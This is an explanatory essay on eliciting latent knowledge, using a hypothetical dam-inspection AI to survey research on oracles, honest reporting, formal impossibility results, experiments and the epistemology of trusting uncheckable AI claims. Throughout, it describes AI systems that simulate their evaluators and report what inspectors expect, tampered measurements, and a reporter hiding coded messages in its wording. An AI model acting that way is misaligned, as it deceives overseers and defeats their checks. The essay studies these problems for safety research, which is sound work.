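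An oracle could therefore take the dam system's activations and a question that nobody had prepared a probe for, such as whether the system had noticed anything at the north end. But an oracle is itself a language model and can draw its own conclusions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. In the dam example, it would recover the sensor readings, judge for itself whether they indicated a crack, and present its judgement as the system's. If the two models usually agreed, the oracle's answers would look accurate. The paper proposes using better conversational data and activations from several layers and tokens at once, but predicts that changing the oracle's main training task would help most.

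The company could give the readings to a copy of the oracle as plain text and look for cases where the copy's opinion differs from the system's. If the oracle reported the system's opinion in those cases, it would be doing more than reading the data for itself. This test works only if the company already knows what the system believes. The Taboo researchers knew the secret word because they had trained the model to hide it, but nobody has trained the dam system to hold a particular belief about the crack.

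## Why correct feedback in training does not guarantee honest answers

If the company can't reliably read the system's opinion from its activations, it could try to train the system to state that opinion. The obvious method is to ask about dams whose condition the inspectors can establish, reward the right answers, and hope the system stays honest about dams they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this may fail. The problem it describes, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train a system to report what it knows about latent facts, which its trainers can't observe and so can't directly reward it for getting right.

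### Two systems with the same score

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video would look good to people. A video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must somehow take account of any such swap or tampering to get the video right. A second part, the reporter, therefore uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure what happened.

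Two different kinds of reporter would give perfect answers in those cases. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever a person watching the video would be right. If the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

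The same thing could happen with dams. Suppose the company trains its system on 1,000 inspections in which the inspectors are always right, because every crack reaches the surface. An honest system gives its own best guess, which is always correct for these easy dams, so it scores 1,000 out of 1,000. An evaluation simulator gets the same score by giving the verdict it expects from the inspectors.

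The company then asks about 100 dams that all have cracks too deep for the inspectors to see. From the acoustic data, the system correctly infers that 90 are cracked and wrongly infers that the other 10 are sound. An honest system reports the 90 cracked dams and makes 10 honest mistakes, while an evaluation simulator that has made the same inferences reports no cracked dams.

More feedback from the same inspectors would make matters worse. They would judge all 100 dams sound, so they would mark the honest system's 90 correct reports as errors and give the simulator full marks.

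The simulator can give false answers without any motive to deceive, because it has learned a rule that fits its training answers perfectly but is about inspectors instead of dams. Removing every motive for lying would therefore not solve the problem.

### Truthfulness and honesty in a formal model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove formal versions of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special points for the system's decision and its reward. In a diagram for the dam, an arrow would run from the crack to the echo readings and another from the readings to the system's answer. No arrow would run straight from the crack to the reward, because the inspectors cannot see the crack. They use one diagram for the world as it is and a second for the world as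 the system believes it to be.

Let Y be the condition of the dam, which is either "cracked" or "sound". The answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o),

where o is what the system has observed and the probabilities are the system's own. An honest answer is therefore whatever the system thinks most likely. If its credence that the dam is cracked is 0.6, the honest answer is "cracked". This is a fairly weak standard of honesty, since a system with a credence of 0.6 and one with a credence of 0.99 would give the same one-word answer.

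An honest answer can be false either because the person giving it doesn't have enough information or because they misinterpret the information they have. For example, an honest football referee may rely on linesmen who are right about offside 99 percent of the time, and follow them when they are wrong. Another honest referee may have linesmen who never make mistakes, but suspect that someone has bribed them and overrule a correct call.

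The first theorem covers systems with neither problem. If a system's observations always determine the right answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct, so a way of answering is truthful exactly when it is honest. Capability here means how close the system comes to the highest possible expected reward when conditions change. The proof relies on earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that a system that does nearly as well as possible across enough changes must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of its environment.

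The condition on observations is demanding because every possible set of readings has to settle the answer with probability 1. If the same echo comes from a crack in 99 dams and from an old seam in the hundredth, even a perfect reasoner answering honestly would be wrong about one dam. The theorem also applies only where the answer affects the reward directly, without first changing something else that the reward depends on.

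Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the information is incomplete, because a system that maximizes how often it is right should always give its best guess. But this requires every answer to be marked correctly, and the company has only its inspectors to do the marking, who can make mistakes.

### What follows when the evaluator is fallible

Inspectors' mistakes can encourage dishonesty when the system can learn to predict them. If the inspectors overlook one crack in ten at random, a system that is sure a dam is cracked will be rewarded 90 percent of the time for answering "cracked" and 10 percent of the time for answering "sound", so the honest answer is still the better choice. But if they overlook every crack behind a steel lining, the system can learn this pattern, and answering "sound" will be rewarded every time for a lined dam that it knows is cracked.

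Friedl and colleagues call mistakes of the second sort learnable. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A system is robustly capable if it gives the answers with the highest expected reward under all the conditions in question. The proof therefore applies only to ideal learners. A real system that fell slightly short might keep reporting cracks behind steel linings and lose some reward for it.

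Their best-known result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all during training. In terms of the dam, the argument goes as follows.

1. On every training dam, the inspectors' verdict is the same as the best guess about the concrete.

2. The goal of giving the true answer and the goal of matching the inspectors therefore recommend the same answers throughout training.

3. Outside training, there are some dams about which the inspectors are wrong. There the two goals recommend different answers.

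4. The training method may produce any system that does as well as possible on the training dams. One of these systems has the goal of matching the inspectors.

5. So the training method may produce an evaluation simulator, even though all of its feedback was correct.

This conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It establishes only that training may produce a simulator, and it gives no probability. The theorem would still hold if 999 training runs out of 1,000 produced honest systems. It rules out certainty, but a company that could accept a small risk would want to know how small the risk was.

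The fourth step is also a substantial assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy "indifferent" between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. Their theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable systems, so the premise already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that correct marks alone cannot remove the indifference. The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest system with certainty. But such a strategy might still favour one of two equally successful systems, and the theorem does not cover that case.

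Actual training methods do have preferences of this kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules earlier. This would favor honesty if honesty were the simpler rule, and it may be. The system has already worked out whether the dam is cracked, so to be honest it would only have to put the result into words, whereas a simulator also needs a model of the inspectors. But a language model has been trained on so much human writing that it may already have a good model of inspectors. If its way of representing concrete is unlike ours, translating from it could be harder than simulating the inspectors. It will probably take experiments to determine which rule is simpler.

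### Better training data

Training on harder dams might not make the system answer honestly. The company's engineers could build test dams with cracks cast deep inside, and have the builders, rather than the inspectors, mark the answers. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this in which one person operates the vault to fool other people and then provides the correct labels. A system that simulated an ordinary observer would do badly, but a system could still do perfectly by simulating a much more thorough person, who checks for every trick that any human might think of. It would give wrong answers only about tricks that depend on something no human understands.

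They next suppose that AI assistants help people understand the world better, so that people can label more cases. Even if these assistants were completely honest, training a large network might uncover useful patterns faster than people could learn to understand them. For example, it may be far easier to train a model that predicts how a protein folds than one that can also explain why. The system would then still use some facts its evaluators did not understand, and a simulation of the best-informed evaluators would still pass every test.

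These objections seem less serious for a crack than for many other facts. The company can drill and find a broken core whether or not anyone understands the echoes. A system that had learned to predict the results of drilling would report deep cracks even if it was only simulating the drillers. The difficulty is greater for questions that no available test would settle, such as whether a newly discovered process in the concrete will cause the dam to fail in fifty years.

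Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. They look for the worst case because they fear that methods that work on today's systems will fail on more capable ones. Their counterexamples are good evidence that a method is not guaranteed to work, but poor evidence of how often it would fail.

### When the machine's concepts are not ours

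The theorems assume that the system and its trainers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question is about one of them. In practice there may be an ontology mismatch, where the system's concepts for understanding the world do not correspond to the concepts in the question.

Some mismatches are easy to handle. People might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor records only what is at each point in space. A translator can find the diamond among the points and check which description fits. If the dam system represented only the stiffness of the concrete at ten million points, a program could search for a surface more than a metre long across which the stiffness drops to almost nothing. Someone would first have to discover that the numbers stood for stiffness, but the translation would then be straightforward.

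Honest answers are harder to get if the system never represents individual cracks. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts human affairs from unfamiliar principles about whole societies, without considering what any individual believes or wants. A dam system might likewise predict leaks from abstract patterns in how thousands of dams age, and never work out whether this dam has a fracture. It could still use the word "crack" where an engineer would, by predicting what engineers say, but it might have no belief about the crack to report. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's picture of the world.

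Christiano and colleagues are most worried about mismatches too messy to describe in this way. Researchers can recognise only some of the calculations inside a large language model, and that proportion may shrink as models improve. If it does, it will become harder to tell whether a model is stating its own conclusions or predicting what a person would say.

A related difficulty appears in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which describes a method that needs no human labels. The method searches for labels that the model finds logically consistent and can predict from one another. To find its limits, the paper tests it on pairs of poems, counting the poem that mentions the sun as the better one but telling the model only to judge which is better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem did not favor poems that mention the sun. To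 recover a distinction that matters to them but not to the system, engineers would have to supply examples of it, and for hidden facts they may have none.

### Trying to favour the honest system

Correct feedback cannot distinguish an honest system from a simulator, so another approach is to add a reward or penalty that can. After publishing its report on the problem, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, held a contest for such ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

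Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers vary more. If a safe diamond and a stolen one look the same on camera, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different ones. But a simulator could earn the same reward by choosing at random among the answers a human observer couldn't rule out.

Sam Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber hides the theft of a diamond by covering the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. He takes one second to put the screen up on his first attempt, half a second on his second, and so on, until on his tenth he is too quick for the camera to record. The last two attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator would describe them in almost the same way. A human simulator would report a theft on the ninth and a safe diamond on the tenth.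 But small changes inside a predictor may not correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stored its conclusions as sentences, inserting the word "not" would be a tiny change but would reverse the meaning, so honest answers would have to change abruptly too.

The most common prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI do some task, on the assumption that true answers are the most useful. But the reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, for example by varying its wording. Limiting the reporter to short, consistent answers would make this harder, though it might still hide a code in its answers to questions that people cannot check. The Center gave these proposals prizes because it thought this last possibility required a more pessimistic assumption about the world.

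These exchanges were theoretical, and nobody in them trained a reporter to test whether it would behave randomly or invent a code.

### Experiments with hidden knowledge

Experiments on this problem require a model with information that its answers do not reveal but that the researchers already have. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the models learned to label a sum as correct in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

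The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's questions, where the correct answer was always the one the model had learned to give. A probe could therefore learn to track either the truth or the model's output, much as the dam system could learn either rule from the inspectors' 1,000 dams. When the researchers changed the name to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts. Results were less predictable in later layers.

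In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best method reached an AUROC of about 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. The label-free search of Burns and colleagues recovered only 15 percent when trained on all the questions together, which is its intended use.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a less ambitious method, which recorded the models' usual activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question that produced unusual ones. This detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any untruthful examples. A detector like this could help the company decide which dams to drill first, but it would not show whether a dam was cracked.

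These results are encouraging because they indicate that training can favour truthful answers. But the models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and a name in the prompt signalled when they should answer wrongly. A system that had learned on its own to simulate inspectors might not keep its conclusions as separate from theirs. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success with a Taboo-playing model like the one in the activation oracle experiment. The researchers recovered the secret word both from the model's answers and from its internal activity, but they also describe this as a proof of concept.

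*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a test closer to the original story. In one of its four datasets, short computer programs put a "diamond" in a "vault" and let a robber and a protector act on it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In the easy programs, all three are positive only if the diamond is there. In some of the hard ones, the robber takes the diamond, but a hard rock and some altered code make all three positive. The task is to tell the real successes from the fake ones without labels for the hard programs. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did worse than a model trained on the true answers.

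More recent tests are less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used two Llama 3.1 models to examine methods that train on easy labelled examples or on no labels. They argue that earlier evaluations were too favourable to these methods in three ways, and they built datasets to correct for each.

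In the first group of datasets, another feature was more prominent to the model than truth. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. In the second group, one answer was much more common than the other, as in a set of computer commands of which 99 percent were safe. The third mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no agreed answer, to test whether the methods would give the opinions middling scores. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped. The dam company would face at least the first two challenges, because the engineers' expectations may be more prominent in its records than the dams' actual condition, and nearly all the dams are presumably sound.

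### Training with more information

One response is to use more than the system's answers in training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to train a second persona inside the same model, which can draw on the model's internal states to reveal what the main persona leaves out. A probe or an oracle instead reads the activations from outside. The second persona might make better use of what the model knows, but the trainers still need to decide which of its disclosures to reward. If they can check only some of them, the persona could learn to disclose what its trainers expect to hear.

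In Harris and colleagues' evaluation-conditioned training, the model still learns from ordinary feedback, but every training example includes a description of the evaluator, which indicates how good the feedback is. When people use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training examples. The dam company might label its records "inspected by eye" or "inspected with ultrasound", and then ask the trained model for the answer that would satisfy an inspector who could see through concrete.

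They tested this on two small models. In the first experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles with correct labels for the slant, shuffled labels, or no labels, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Before this training, an automated judge rated 82.0 percent of the model's responses even-handed. That fell to 49.8 percent after training without labels, 49.4 percent with shuffled labels, and 64.8 percent with correct labels, so correct labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

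In the second experiment, Qwen2.5 7B judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and the evaluator gave some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. Telling the model how easily the evaluator was swayed, and then describing one that could not be swayed, reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 47.9 to 21.6 percent on average. Three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

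This may not help with hidden cracks. In the addition experiment, the reward for accepting a wrong answer varied from half to one and a half times the reward for rejecting it, so the model was exposed to some evaluators for whom accuracy earned a higher reward. But no inspector in the dam company's records ever rewarded a report of a crack that inspectors cannot see. The system would have to extrapolate from inspectors who miss such cracks to one who does not, and it might instead simulate what people *imagine* a perfect inspector would say.

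Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a more radical change, which they call Scientist AI. The system would explain observations and answer questions with explicit probabilities, instead of acting in the world to achieve goals or please people. Without goals of its own, it would have no reason to hide a crack from the engineers. But a system that simulates its evaluators can fail to report a crack without any motive to hide it, and Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to Scientist AI as well. If its makers train it on answers that evaluators have marked, it too may learn to predict what the evaluators would conclude. If they train it to explain sensor data instead, they avoid that problem, but they still have to make sure that what it labels "a hidden crack" is a break in the concrete and not an inspector's opinion that there is one.

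## When it is justified to believe a machine one cannot check

No training method described so far guarantees an honest system, so the company may have to decide whether to believe the verdict on its dam without being able to check it. It is easy to confuse whether the system has good grounds for denying that the dam has a crack with whether the manager has good grounds for accepting the denial.

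Either the system or the manager can have good grounds when the other has none. If the system has read the echoes correctly, but the manager bought it yesterday from a stranger and knows nothing about its record, she has poor grounds for believing it even though its own grounds are excellent. If the system has been right about hundreds of dams, but a fault last night cut it off from the sensors and it is now guessing, she may have good reason to accept a claim that it has no good reason to make.

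### Reliability, testimony and reflective knowledge

Reliabilists judge a system by how often its method leads to the truth. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, takes this approach. On this view, a system's outputs are justified if it reliably tracks the truth, even if it has no intentions and no understanding of truth.

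Reliabilism is harder to apply to the manager, because her own method can be described in more than one way. "Believing this system about dams" may be right 99 times in 100, while "believing any machine that sounds sure of itself" is right much less often, and she may be doing both at once. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes a partial answer from Andrea Ferrario. On this view, the manager's confidence in the system is justified if she formed it using a method that tends to judge systems' trustworthiness correctly. Comparing the system's past verdicts with drilled cores would qualify, unlike being impressed by its prose.

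Many accounts of testimony require a human expert to be sincere as well as competent. A consultant who understands concrete perfectly is no help if she tells clients what they want to hear. An evaluation simulator has the same defect. On these accounts, a machine's record of correct answers is therefore not enough to justify believing it if a simulator would have given the same answers.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine can testify. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier, because it takes no responsibility for what it asserts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and deny that a language model can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) replies that people already treat AI systems' factual claims as testimony, and refuse to do so only when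 the systems describe their own inner states. This describes how people behave, but they could be wrong to treat those factual claims as testimony.

The company can rely on a thermometer without treating its readings as testimony. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, observe that people trust clocks and measuring instruments because of how they are designed and calibrated, and because of experience using them. But a thermometer shows the same temperature to everyone, whereas a language model's answer can depend on what the user seems to want. The company therefore has reason to test for something like sincerity, even if the model has no beliefs to be sincere about.

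Karnatak and colleagues try to do this without attributing beliefs to machines. They replace sincerity with responsiveness to the people who depend on the source, and derive three conditions that a system must meet together:

- Epistemic humility: the system makes the limits of its reliability clear, tells people what to do about them, and does not drop the warning when a user presses for a firmer answer.
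- Epistemic access: people can see which evidence supports a claim and how strongly, and can challenge the claim.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system does not discount what people know because of who they are. If a maintenance worker reports damp in a tunnel, it gives the report proper weight although he is not an engineer.

These conditions seem too strict for deciding whether to believe something. A system that was right about 99 dams in 100 but could not show its evidence would fail the second condition, yet people living below a dam would be foolish to ignore the system's warning.

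The most demanding view requires reasons that the person can grasp. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, calls this reflective knowledge. People who have it understand the basis on which a claim counts as true or, where they don't, consistently assess how reliable their source is. Within their own field, they have a duty both to understand the basis and to assess the source. Hila accepts that language models can be reliable, but argues that they only pass on information whose basis people have already established. Hila fears that people who get correct answers this way will stop trying to understand why the answers are correct.

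Even if the dam is sound, engineers who cannot follow how the system interprets the echoes do not understand why. They can still examine the system's record, as Hila requires. Hila's description of the machine fits a chatbot repeating a textbook better than it fits this system, because nobody has established whether the dam has a crack, so a correct verdict would be a discovery.

For a decision about the reservoir, reliability seems to matter most, since whether the dam holds depends on the concrete and not on anyone's understanding of it. But reasons that the engineers can understand are useful even to a reliabilist. If the engineers know that the system's verdict depends on the concrete being dry, and they find that it is wet, they learn that the system's track record may not apply to this dam.

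### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses what he calls the principle of epistemic deference. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, summarises it as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs whenever feasible, because they are more likely to be true than ours. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to the machine's beliefs, and the company has only its statements. To apply the principle, the company would need evidence that the system is superior on this question and that it says what it believes.

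*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts two views of deferring to a machine: pre-emption, in which the machine's verdict replaces the user's own reasons, and a "total evidence" view, in which the verdict is one reason among others. Linda Zagzebski defended pre-emption for human authorities. The main argument for it is that when a source has a reliably better track record than you, mixing its verdicts with your own opinions will make you right less often.

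A calculation shows how much the mixing can reduce accuracy. Suppose the system judges 99 percent of dams correctly, the engineers judge 80 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, out of 1,000 dams, both will be right on 792, both wrong on 2, only the system right on 198, and only the engineers right on 8. A manager who always follows the system will be right 990 times. If she settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, she will be right about 895 times.

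The same figures show what she loses by ignoring the engineers. When they agree with the system, it is wrong about 2 dams in 794. When they disagree, it is wrong about 8 in 206, or roughly one in 26. She should still bet on the system, but a disagreement makes an error about 15 times as likely, which is a good reason to drill at those dams first. (The engineers at our dam used the same data as the system. If the same things mislead them both, their dissent is a weaker warning than this.)

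Someone who weighs the evidence correctly does at least as well as someone who practises pre-emption, letting the machine's judgement replace her own. A defender of pre-emption can reply that people do not weigh the evidence correctly. Karnatak and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people reject superior automated advice after seeing the system make minor mistakes. A manager who allows herself to overrule the system might also do so whenever draining the reservoir would be inconvenient.

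Lange thinks the standard objections to pre-emption are more serious for machines than for people. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. A machine may also give no sign that something is wrong, whereas an expert may hesitate or contradict herself. A doctor who abandons her reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons of her own. Specialists who always defer may also lose the skill they need to notice a mistake.

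He proposes that users defer by default to a system of proven superiority, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

1. The claim lies outside the area in which the system's performance has been validated.

2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.

3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.

4. The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

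The engineers' dissent does not by itself meet the third condition, because the system has done better than they have on every structural problem so far. Their echo readings do not meet the fourth, because the system had those readings too. But if a retired foreman remembered that his crew had poured the north end during a hard frost, that would be new evidence, and the company could give it to the system and ask again. The first condition is the most troublesome, because if every crack in the system's record reached the surface, nobody has tested its verdicts on hidden ones.

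Lange presents this as a way of weighing evidence, but under it users simply defer when none of the four conditions holds, so in ordinary cases it comes close to pre-emption. He accepts that few current systems would qualify for such deference. The nearest examples are narrow, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results.

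### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose the company picks 300 of the system's claims at random, checks them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the claims are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1 percent this is about 0.049. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which the probability is exactly 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

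Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. The bound means that a system with an error rate above 1 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting through the checks without a mistake. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the error rate is below 1 percent.

The bound depends on the claims being independent. If the 300 claims came from only 30 dams, and the system tended to be right or wrong about everything at a given dam, the record would count as about 30 checks and the bound would be nearly 10 percent. The number of cracked dams also matters. If only 3 of 300 dams were cracked, a system with a perfect record would have detected only three cracks, and the upper bound on the share of cracks it misses would be 63 percent.

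A larger problem is that the company can check only some kinds of claim. Let 10 percent of the system's claims be of a kind that nobody can check, such as claims about hidden cracks. The 300 checks limit the error rate among the other 90 percent to about 1 percent, but they put no limit on the uncheckable claims. If all of those were false, the error rate over all claims would be

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, or about 11 percent.

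Checking 3,000 claims without finding an error would lower the 11 percent figure only to about 10.1 percent. Even 11 percent is too reassuring for the dam, because the verdict on the hidden crack is among the tenth of claims that cannot be checked. The checks alone are compatible with any error rate from 0 to 100 percent in that tenth.

If a system uses the same sensors and similar reasoning to find surface cracks, which people can check, and hidden cracks, which they cannot, its success with surface cracks is some evidence that it is right about hidden ones. But the evidence is weak, because hidden cracks may be harder to detect, and training could correct the system's mistakes about surface cracks but not about hidden ones. Even a perfect record on checkable claims does not rule out an evaluation simulator.

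There is evidence that language models' confidence becomes less trustworthy as questions get harder. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A company that tested the system only on easy dams might conclude that "90 percent sure" was a cautious estimate, when it was too high for a difficult dam. Lack and colleagues warn against inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. They cite a review which found that very few of the studies claiming AI had surpassed clinicians were designed in a way that could show it.

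Claims that seem uncheckable are often just expensive to check, so the company can test a sample of them. If it drilled at 60 dams chosen at random from those with no sign of damage on the surface, and the system was right about all of them, the upper bound on its error rate for that group would be about 5 percent. The company could not drill at a dam that was ground into gravel in 1950, so it could only argue from similar cases.

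### One AI vouching for another

Instead of drilling, the company could ask a second AI system whether the first is right. The manager would need grounds for trusting the second system. If she trusted it because the first one recommended it, she would be reasoning in a circle, and if she asked a third system, she would need grounds for trusting that one too. A good track record for the second system would give her independent grounds, but only for the kinds of claim in the record.

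This kind of circle can be hard to notice inside an AI agent, a program in which a language model calls tools such as databases, calculators or other models. The dam system might draft the claim that the concrete is sound and send it to a tool called "structural expert", which is just another language model. This second model receives the same readings and returns the same conclusion. The software stores its reply alongside the sensor data, and the result appears in the final report as confirmed by a structural expert.

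*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that passing a claim through a tool does not by itself add justification. A step adds support only if it brings in new observations or new rules of inference that someone has independently validated. A sensor reading or a database query can therefore add support, and a calculation can safely derive what the observations imply. Another model's opinion is still a hypothesis, however capable the model. The paper recommends that agent software label each result by the kind of tool that produced it, so that the software cannot count an opinion as an observation.

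They also offer a theorem that circular justification is inevitable in software that treats every tool's output as an observation. The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. The paper includes no experiments, so it does not show how often agents make this mistake or how much harm it does.

Their claim that a better model cannot help goes too far if it means that a second opinion is never evidence. The company can observe that the second system rated the dam as sound. If that system's ratings depend on the condition of the concrete, this observation is evidence about the concrete, as an outside consultant's opinion would be. The system's record might add to that evidence, but labeling the tool an "expert" does not.

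How much a second opinion adds depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 10 of every 100 difficult dams.

| How their mistakes overlap | Dams on which they agree | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 82 | 1 (1.2 percent) |
| Half of each system's mistakes are shared | 90 | 5 (5.6 percent) |
| Identical | 100 | 10 (10 percent) |

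If the second system is effectively a copy of the first, its agreement leaves the risk at 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, agreement reduces the risk to about 1 percent. The company therefore has reason to choose a second system from a different developer, trained on different data and using different measurements, such as how far the dam tilts as the reservoir fills. New measurements would count as new support even by Romanchuk and Bondar's standard.

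Even two systems from rival developers could have learned from the same inspectors' verdicts and now be predicting what the inspectors would say. Their agreement would then be evidence about the inspectors' judgment rather than the dam's condition. The company can compare the two systems' mistakes at dams it has drilled, but the systems may share more of their mistakes at dams where nobody could correct them.

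### Whether people's trust follows reliability

A manager may have good evidence about a system's reliability and still be swayed by something else. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, and a person can have one without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which 26 people used both an ordinary interface and one that set out the evidence for each claim in an AI's answer. They reported less trust in the AI when they saw the evidence, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they relied on it.

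Many AI systems now display their reasoning, or a summary of it, which might help people judge their answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using 125 high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers, while the other four groups each also saw a different kind of explanation.

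| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the full reasoning, which increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. On problems they said they could not solve, participants who saw the full reasoning judged 58.9 percent of answers correctly, compared with 46.7 percent for those who saw only the answer. Participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But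 each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

People in the study accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even when they could see the full reasoning. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right. This should worry a reliabilist even if the machine is good, because accepting an answer whenever its reasoning seems helpful is a poor way to tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones.

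A larger experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 people saw one AI judgement about a moral scenario, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a deliberate error. People reported an error in 69.0 percent of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 percent of those missing an essential step. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound cases. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors, but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

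Trust fell when the reasoning was flawed, from an average of 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning to 2.22 when it contained an invented detail. But trust was much more closely tied to whether people agreed with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. Moral judgements differ from claims about concrete, and people may reasonably trust a system more if it shares their values. Still, the result suggests that a manager who hopes the dam is sound may find little wrong with a report that agrees with her, especially if it leaves out the one reading that matters.

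Citations have mixed effects on how well people judge a machine's answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even though they barely supported the claim. People also have to look at the sources, and Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 percent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them. They also cite a finding that explanations increased trust even when their content was random.

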